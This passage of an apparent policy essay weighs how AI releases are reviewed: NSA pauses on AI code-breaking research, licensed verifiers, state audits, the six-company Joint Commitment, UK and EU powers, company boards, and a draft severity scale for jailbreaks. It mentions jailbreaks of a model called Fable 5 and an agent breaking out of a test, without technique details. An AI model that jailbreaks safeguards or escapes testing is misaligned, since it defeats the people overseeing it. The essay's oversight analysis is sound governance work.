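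A Reuters story the next day, carried by Geo News as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), was more definite. Two unnamed sources said Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused such research at the NSA's request, and one said Anthropic had been waiting since October. The agency was also considering rules that would require security clearances for sensitive cryptography work in the AI industry and let it see any significant code-breaking result first. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them.

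Limiting the work to a small, cleared team makes sense if the main danger is a leak, but it also excludes people who could find or fix weaknesses. AI companies employ many foreign experts, and one source told Reuters that some cryptographers might be barred from seeing their own work once the government classified it.

The NSA also has a conflict of interest. It protects American systems and breaks other countries' codes, so it could gain from keeping a weakness secret for longer than the public would want. So far its behavior gives little reason to suspect it of doing so, because according to VandeHei it warned the public sooner than even the companies had expected.

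### Whether a pause would work

Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for helping to put cryptography on firm mathematical foundations, supports secrecy about dangerous details but not a slowdown in research. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, welcomes cooperation between AI laboratories, security agencies and cryptographers, and says that responsible disclosure is essential when defenders need time to respond. But she argues that people trust encryption because experts have spent decades trying to break it in the open, and that nobody can assume a mathematical discovery will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. (She co-founded a company that sells encryption products.)

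The security expert Christopher Soghoian made the second point more bluntly to Reuters: "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." Sam Altman disagreed about who should decide, saying on a podcast that code-breaking was a special case where the government was right to control how the work is done and who sees the results.

Governments have sometimes kept mathematical secrets for a long time. In the 1970s, IBM researchers designing the DES encryption standard discovered a powerful way of breaking ciphers, now called differential cryptanalysis. After talking to the NSA, IBM kept it quiet. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published the method around 1990, more than 15 years later. DES resisted the attack well because its designers had known about it, but the secrecy left people designing other ciphers in those years without warning, and some of their ciphers turned out to be weak.

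A secret would probably not last that long now. Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses separately within months, which suggests that other capable laboratories could too. Suppose three foreign groups each have a 5 percent chance per month of finding the same weakness. The chance that at least one finds it within six months is

1 − (1 − 0.05)¹⁸ = 0.60.

If the government's public warning makes them search harder and raises the monthly chance to 8 percent, the figure becomes 0.78. The warning could still be worth giving, because defenders who don't know about the problem won't hurry to replace their encryption. Some of the harm may also come later, since a spy agency can record encrypted messages today and read them once it can break the encryption.

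A pause in American research does not stop those three groups from making the discovery themselves, but it does reduce how much they can steal. VandeHei reports that intelligence officials feared China would steal the laboratories' work. The value of a pause therefore depends on whether a rival is more likely to steal the discovery or to make it independently, and no public evidence settles this. If independent discovery is likely, a pause reduces the time American researchers have to find other weaknesses before rivals do. One of Reuters' sources said the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months, while some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. On those figures, a longer pause could use up most of that time.

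Goldwasser's argument works better for encryption than for viruses. The weaknesses in encryption exist whether or not anyone looks for them, and a replacement is ready for the affected systems. Fouchier's virus, as far as anyone knew, did not exist until his team made it, and no software update could protect people from it. Reviewers can prevent this kind of danger if they assess the experiment before it begins, but by the time of publication they can only try to contain it.

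### Danger as an excuse

*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey of 524 people who had published at leading machine-learning conferences. They were surveyed in September and October 2019, while OpenAI was still withholding the full GPT-2. Most respondents supported openness, but 59 percent also supported "pre-publication review" of work with some chance of harmful effects. While 84 percent thought researchers must always share a general description of their methods, only 22 percent thought they must always share the trained model.

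These answers are seven years old and come from the 17 percent of invited researchers who responded. They show that a field with a strong tradition of openness was not opposed to review in principle, but researchers who support review may not accept every reviewer. Respondents trusted scientific organizations most to shape AI in the public's interest, and those working in the United States rated their trust in the American military at an average of 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 3. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, so researchers might have resisted its reported plans more than one would expect from the 59 percent figure.

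Researchers also had reason to doubt companies' motives. Whittlestone and Ovadya noted that some critics thought OpenAI withheld GPT-2 to create hype. They worried that laboratories could use the danger of misuse as an excuse to keep advances to themselves, and thought that established procedures and institutions could reduce this risk. A company could use the same excuse to bury a study showing that its safeguards fail, since such a study may in fact contain details that would help an attacker.

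Suppose a laboratory's reviewers see 20 dangerous papers and 50 that are harmless but embarrassing. If they block 90 percent of the dangerous papers and use danger as a pretext to block 20 percent of the embarrassing ones, they block 18 dangerous papers and 10 harmless ones. More than a third of the blocked papers are then harmless, but outsiders cannot tell which because they cannot read any of them.

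Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *Publication Norms for Responsible AI* (2020) proposed panels of outside experts and a record of papers rejected as too risky, including each paper's field and its authors' institution. Such a record could reveal that a company's reviewers block its safety research far more often than its other work. The record would be harder to publish for a field like cryptography, which involves so few laboratories that even an entry reading "encryption, November 2026" would hint at what the rejected paper contained. An outside panel could read the full record in private, but its members would then know every secret in it.

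## Arrangements that combine one authority with many reviewers

An outside panel that reads the papers a company has blocked can criticize the company's reviewers but not overrule them. Most proposals for AI releases divide the work similarly. Many people look for dangers, fewer judge how serious they are, and at most one body can stop the release.

| Arrangement | Who searches and judges | Who can block | Who pays | Appeal | More likely error |
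|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licensed verifiers (draft federal bill) | Private firms with a government license | Nobody directly | The developer | In court, if the government sues | Wrongful release |
| Yearly audits (Illinois) | An auditor the developer hires | Nobody, though the state can seek fines | The developer | In court, if the state sues | Wrongful release |
| Joint Commitment (six companies) | A company team and a hired auditor | The company | The company | None | Wrongful release |
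| Testing institute with legal powers (Britain, under debate) | AISI | Undecided | Taxpayers | Undecided | Wrongful block, if the public blames it only for visible harm |
| European Union rules | The developer, outside evaluators and EU officials | The European Commission, within the EU | Mostly the developer | EU courts | Wrongful release, since a model can go out first |
| Company review board | The company's staff | The board | The company | The company's directors | Wrongful release |
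| Release authority fed by several institutes | The institutes test and the authority decides | The authority | Governments or a levy | A new panel or a court | Wrongful block |

### Private verifiers with a government license

In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed that governments license private companies to regulate AI developers. The government would set a goal, such as a maximum accident rate. Each developer would have to buy oversight from a licensed regulator but could choose which one, so the regulators would compete to find better ways of meeting the goal. A regulator that failed to meet the goal would lose its license. Hadfield and Clark expected private regulators to hire experts and change their methods faster than a government agency could.

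The plan works best where failures are common enough to show which regulators are lax. Suppose the developers under a careful regulator have a 0.1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and those under a lax regulator have a 1 percent chance. After ten years, the lax regulator would still have a clean record about 90 percent of the time. The government would need some other way to identify lax regulators, such as giving them models with planted dangerous abilities to see whether they find them.

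In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, that would adopt much of this plan. Every large developer would have to hire at least one private verifier licensed by CAISI (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026). The verifier would assess whether the developer had reduced the risks of cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control to an acceptable level. CAISI could also suspend a verifier or refer its findings to the Attorney General (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 813*, 2026). CAISI is small, and checking the verifiers' work would add a lot to its workload.

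IAPP's *A view from DC* adds that the verifiers would carry out audits twice a year and get a liability shield. The shield would let verifiers criticize a rich developer without fear of a ruinous lawsuit, but it could also protect verifiers that carelessly approved a dangerous model.

The two representatives have since introduced the FRONTIER Act, a narrower bill on audits and transparency reports (Washington Examiner, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, calls it a meaningful step but argues that oversight begins too late if companies don't keep records as they make decisions. An auditor who arrives six months after a release can rerun a test, but needs written records to find out what executives knew at the time.

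California passed a weaker version in September 2026. SB 813 would originally have created a seven-member commission to set safety standards. The state's Chamber of Commerce objected that no seven people could know enough about every industry that uses AI. The final text drops the commission and requires an existing state agency to write rules for designating verifiers by January 1, 2028 (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). The agency must consult working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. A companion law creates a register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) describes both laws.

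Developers don't have to hire one of California's verifiers. Some may do so anyway, because a court can consider an audit if someone sues over harm from a model, though the audit doesn't settle the case. This also gives developers a reason to want a lenient auditor. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than people.

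### Audits required by state law

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act rely mainly on disclosure. Large developers must publish how they manage catastrophic risks and must report serious incidents within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. An earlier version of SB 53 also required a yearly independent audit, but the legislature dropped that requirement. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that a similar requirement did not become law in New York.

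Industry groups opposing another California bill argued that AI auditing was "virtually non-existent" as a profession, with no common standards and too few resources. This is partly true, and the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) agrees that it is notoriously hard to build tests that measure what assessors want to know. But people are unlikely to train as AI auditors if no one is required to hire them. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) sees SB 53 as a first step that will produce evidence for later laws, and thinks California must strengthen outside evaluation.

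From January 1, 2028, Illinois will require developers that build the largest models and have revenue above $500 million to hire an independent auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway et al., 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The auditor reports on whether the developer has substantially complied with the law and assesses its internal controls. Within 30 days, the developer must publish a redacted copy of the report and send it to the state.

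The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version one chamber sent to the other, gives the auditor access to everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of published documents. The developer can require auditors to read them on its premises and can restrict note-taking. These limits reduce the risk of leaks but make it harder for a second auditor to check the first one's work.

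The audit's main weakness is that it measures a company against a framework the company wrote. A developer could set a high threshold for calling a model dangerous, follow its own rules, and pass. The draft federal bill is stronger here because its verifiers would also judge whether the framework is good enough.

A yearly audit is also too slow to act as a gate. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra only 75 days apart, so an auditor could easily arrive after the company had replaced the model. Audits could still improve releases indirectly by catching bad habits, such as skipping tests when a deadline is close. The fines probably add little pressure. A first violation costs at most $1 million, or 0.2 percent of revenue for the smallest developer the law covers, and later ones cost up to $3 million.

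### Who pays the auditor

Illinois and California both let a developer pay its reviewer but forbid payment that depends on the result. This rules out an obvious bribe but doesn't remove the hope of repeat business, which helped to corrupt auditors in Gujarat. An auditor that makes a profit of $1 million a year from a client and expects to keep that client for five more years has $5 million to lose by upsetting it, even though no single fee depends on what the auditor finds.

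Independent funding for reviewers would need to be large. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in used $400,000 worth of tokens, on credits that OpenAI paid for. Few nonprofits could afford many such investigations, and this one would have been shallower if METR had refused the credits.

In June 2026 Anthropic proposed paying evaluators from government funds or a common pool, so that they would not depend on any one developer. It also wanted them to be free to publish criticism as long as they left out confidential information. In Illinois, the emergency management agency can already charge large developers a share of the cost of administering the state's AI law. A legislature could extend such a fee to cover audits and let the agency choose the auditors.

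### The Joint Commitment

The Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, which six companies signed with President Trump in September, starts much sooner than the Illinois audits. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), the commitment also calls for an internal team to check each company's controls and makes the board committee responsible for making sure problems get fixed. The controls apply during training as well as after release, so they could catch an agent that breaks out of a test before anyone considers releasing it.

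The commitment had no dates until December 3. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that each company has promised to hire an auditor, form its internal team and announce a plan for technical controls by December 31. Minimum internal standards for those controls must be in place by January 31, 2027, and the board committee should aim to meet by then.

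The auditors have no deadline. The board will probably have little to review at its first meetings, since an auditor hired in late December can't test standards that may not exist until the end of January. The promises remain voluntary, and the company decides what to do about a bad report.

In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) calls the commitment a positive step in many ways, though one that leaves other questions open. The commitment could be much more useful if the companies publish the auditors' reports, because outsiders could then compare what the six auditors looked for and missed. Without the reports, outsiders will learn little more than that the companies have auditors. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set common standards, which could lead all six auditors to overlook the same dangers.

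### Legal powers in Britain and Europe

Testing is still voluntary in Britain. eWEEK's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) reports that the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, defended that system in July but declined to rule out legislation. Ministers later tabled the inspection clause mentioned earlier. As of mid-November, Britain still had no legal right of access.

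A right of access would change less for the leading developers than it might seem, because AISI already gets recent models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI before release, according to Narayan. The right would matter more if a developer became less cooperative, or if another government asked it to hold back, as the White House did in September. Parliament would also have to decide what AISI is entitled to test, because an agent with internet access and passwords can do far more than the same model in a chat window.

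Giving AISI the power to block releases could make it worse at finding weaknesses in models. Anthropic showed the institute weaknesses that the company already knew about, and it might have been less open if AISI could have used them to block a release. In American aviation, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes and makes recommendations, while the FAA decides whether to ground aircraft. Britain could separate the jobs in a similar way by letting AISI test models and publish its findings, and giving a regulator the power to block releases.

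The European Union already has the power to withdraw models. Its AI Act puts duties on developers of general-purpose models, and a code of practice from July 2025 sets out how to meet them. Developers that sign the code's safety chapter agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their riskiest models. They are exempt if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they search for a qualified evaluator and can't find one. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, while Meta refused.

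Under the Act's timetable, the European Commission could begin enforcing these duties on August 2, 2026. It can demand access to a model, appoint independent experts to evaluate it, fine the developer, and order it to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A scientific panel can also alert the Commission to a danger, so the EU combines many possible reviewers with one body that can block a model.

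However, a developer doesn't need the Commission's permission before a release. That makes wrongful blocks less likely, but a recall order would come too late once the weights are published. The exception for a shortage of evaluators could become a large loophole if industry groups are right that hardly any evaluators exist. These powers are only four months old, so there is little evidence of how quickly the Commission would use them.

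### Review boards inside companies

A company's own board can examine a secret model without sending it anywhere and can stop a release the same day. In September 2024, OpenAI said that its Safety and Security Committee, made up of board members, could delay a release until the company dealt with safety concerns. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, later declined to tell the Associated Press whether the committee had ever done so, because its proceedings were confidential. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether such a committee allows releases because it finds nothing wrong or because it never objects to anything.

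Companies can also bypass their boards or dissolve them. Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint board to review major releases, but in 2022 Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India without the board's approval. Microsoft first denied this and then confirmed it to the New York Times. Google dissolved its external advisory council on AI ethics in 2019, about a week after announcing its members, following protests over whom it had chosen.

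There seems to be no good data on how often company AI boards make mistakes, but hospitals and universities have for decades used internal boards to review research on people. Green, Lowery and colleagues (2006) needed approval from 43 boards at American veterans' hospitals for one low-risk study. One board exempted it from review, ten used a quick procedure, 31 required a full review, and one rejected it as too risky. A single board now reviews most federally funded studies that run at several American sites, which avoids these contradictions but lets one board's mistake affect every site.

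AI companies' boards probably err toward approval, the opposite of hospital boards, because the company earns money from releases. Board members would be harder to pressure if they had fixed terms, direct contact with outside evaluators and the right to publish a refusal. They would still depend on staff to tell them what the model can do, and the dismissals at OpenAI may have made staff more careful about what they say.

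### One authority supplied by several institutes

In the most complete combination, several institutes would test a model and one authority would decide whether to allow its release. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed something similar in June 2026, modeled on the FAA. Qualified third parties would test the most powerful models for four risks: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. The government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed. The Commerce Department took Fable 5 offline that same month, so Amodei was partly asking for a power the government had already found another way to use, though his proposal would add published standards and tests.

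European medicine regulation uses this structure. The European Medicines Agency's main committee has members from each EU country, and experts from national agencies lead the assessment of each drug. The committee recommends whether to approve the drug, and the European Commission makes the decision. If members disagree, the agency publishes the minority's position and reasons. Fees from drug companies pay for most of this work, but a company can't get the same EU-wide license by paying a more lenient agency instead.

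Drugs are easier to regulate than AI in one important way, because a drug doesn't change during a trial, even one that takes years. An AI authority would have only weeks to review a model. It would also need the reviewing institutes to run different tests, so that they don't all make the same errors.

The authority's own reliability would matter as much as the number of institutes. If it always followed the majority of three independent institutes, the error rates would be the earlier 0.104 for wrongful releases and 0.028 for wrongful blocks. If it overruled the majority in one case out of 20 for political reasons unrelated to the danger, those rates would rise to 0.144 and 0.075, nearly tripling the wrongful blocks. Requiring the authority to publish the institutes' recommendations with its decision would at least make such cases visible.

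### A common scale for jailbreaks

The Fable 5 recall happened partly because nobody had agreed how serious a jailbreak had to be before a model should come down. After restoring the model, Anthropic published an early draft of a severity scale that it had been developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each is meant to be several times more serious than the last. A reviewer scores four things:

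- **Capability gain.** How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond tools that are already available. The top score is for output that matches an expert's work or greatly speeds up experts.
- **Breadth.** How many kinds of target or attack the same technique works on. A technique that works on a single software flaw scores zero.
- **Ease of weaponization.** How little effort and skill it takes to turn the known technique into a working attack.
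- **Discoverability.** How easily an attacker could get hold of the technique. One that is already public gets the full score, while one that took specialists months to find, or that a trusted reporter keeps secret, scores zero.

The sum gives a provisional level. Reviewers can raise it, for example if no fix is likely soon, but they can't lower it. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, no matter how broad or easy it is.

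Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak that made a model find Log4Shell in December 2021, before any other tool could, would have been serious, but the same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw.

With a scale like this, many people can search for flaws without each having the power to stop a release. In the earlier example, five teams examined 1,000 models, caught 67 of the 100 flawed ones, and wrongly flagged about 204 sound ones. If a panel then graded every report and was right 90 percent of the time, it would uphold about 60 of the correct reports and 20 of the false alarms. That is three times as many real flaws as a single team would catch without a panel, with fewer than half the false alarms.

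If Anthropic is right that much weaker models could reproduce what Amazon found, the Amazon jailbreak would probably have scored zero on the scale, and a government that had adopted the scale would have had little reason to demand a shutdown over it. But officials were also worried about the next jailbreak, and the scale doesn't measure the likelihood that a worse one exists, because it only grades techniques that have already been found.

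The companies that drafted the scale would have their own safeguards graded by it, and the way it measures capability gain could favor them. It compares a jailbreak with what is already available, which makes sense for any single case but means that the same output scores lower as capable models spread. If every developer loosened its safeguards a little, each could point to the others' models to show that its own jailbreaks added nothing, while attackers gained a great deal overall. The rule against lowering a score works against the companies' interest, so the draft isn't simply self-serving. Anthropic has also asked academics and governments for criticism, but it has not named an outside body to assign the scores, and a company that grades its own jailbreaks has a reason to give them low scores at the start.

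A common scale doesn't guarantee consistent ratings. Security experts rate the severity of software flaws with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). In *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (2024), Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues asked 59 CVSS users to rate flaws they had rated before, and 68 percent gave different severity ratings the second time. The jailbreak scale needs a similar trial, in which several institutes grade the same reports separately, before anyone relies on it to decide a recall.

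### Choosing reviewers and recording what they think

Drawing reviewers by lot makes it harder for a developer to find a friendly one. Suppose that one of six auditors approves everything and the others each approve a dangerous model 20 percent of the time. A developer with a dangerous model is sure of approval if it can choose its auditor. If a lottery picks the auditor, the chance of approval falls to 33 percent. If the lottery picks two auditors and both must approve, the chance falls to 9 percent.

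The best evidence for assigning reviewers by lottery is the Gujarat experiment, though it also changed the auditors' pay and checked their work. None of the American laws or agreements described above uses a lottery. A lottery would help much less if only two or three organizations could do the work, because a developer could get to know all of them.

The order in which reviewers hear from one another also matters. Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) asked 144 students in Zurich to estimate facts such as crime figures. When the students could see one another's answers, their estimates became more similar, but the group did not become more accurate. A review panel whose members converged in this way would look more certain than it should.

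But discussion can also help. Navajas and colleagues (2018) asked 5,180 people questions, first individually and then in groups of five. People talked within their own group but not with other groups. The average of four groups' answers was more accurate than the average of thousands of individual answers. For AI, this suggests letting the staff of each institute argue freely and then submit a verdict before they see any other institute's. Institutes that write joint reports, like the one on Kimi K3, skip that step. The experiments used factual questions with known answers, so they are weaker evidence about judging how criminals might use a model.

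Publishing dissents would show the public when a decision was close and which of two explanations for "low risk" a reviewer believed. METR did something similar when it released both its original and its revised review of Anthropic. But publicity can make reviewers worry about their reputations. In laboratory experiments by Fehrler and Hughes (2018), committee members who cared about appearing competent shared information less well when outsiders could see what each of them did. Publishing the dissenting reasons without names is a reasonable compromise, though no study seems to have tested it for AI reviews.

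### Temporary holds and appeals

A reviewer with serious doubts could have the power to delay a release instead of vetoing it permanently. Suppose any one of the three reviewers from earlier sections can hold a model for two weeks, but a permanent block needs two of them. When only one objects, the others use the two weeks to investigate. If the investigation confirms a real danger half the time and never condemns a safe model, the chance of a wrongful release falls from 0.104 under the plain majority rule to 0.056. However, 24 percent of safe models come out two weeks late. If release required unanimous approval, 27 percent of safe models would never come out.

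Similarly, a US federal judge can issue an emergency order without hearing from the other side, but the order normally expires after 14 days unless the judge extends it for good reason. Under such a rule, the Commerce Department could still have taken Fable 5 offline in an afternoon, but it would have had to show Anthropic its evidence within two weeks or let the model back online. There is no direct evidence on how well timed holds would work for AI. An official could also renew a hold repeatedly, so each renewal should require a higher standard of proof.

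If the authority doesn't decide before its deadline, the default should depend on the kind of release. A hosted model can reasonably be released, because the developer can still shut it down. Open weights can't be recalled once published, so the developer should need the authority's approval first.

Letting developers appeal blocked releases reduces wrongful blocks but increases wrongful releases, because nobody appeals an approval on behalf of the people it might harm. Suppose one reviewer blocks 10 percent of safe models and approves 20 percent of dangerous ones, and every blocked developer appeals to a second, independent reviewer with the same error rates. Wrongful blocks fall to 1 percent of safe models, but wrongful releases rise to 36 percent of dangerous ones, because either reviewer can now approve a release alone.

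An authority can limit this by requiring appellants to present new evidence or identify a specific mistake. It can also let an institute appeal against an approval. Drug companies in Europe can ask for a second examination, and the committee must then appoint a different lead assessor, so that nobody is reviewing their own judgement. For AI, the new assessor should also see the first reviewer's evidence and objections, which are the best information about what might be wrong with the model.
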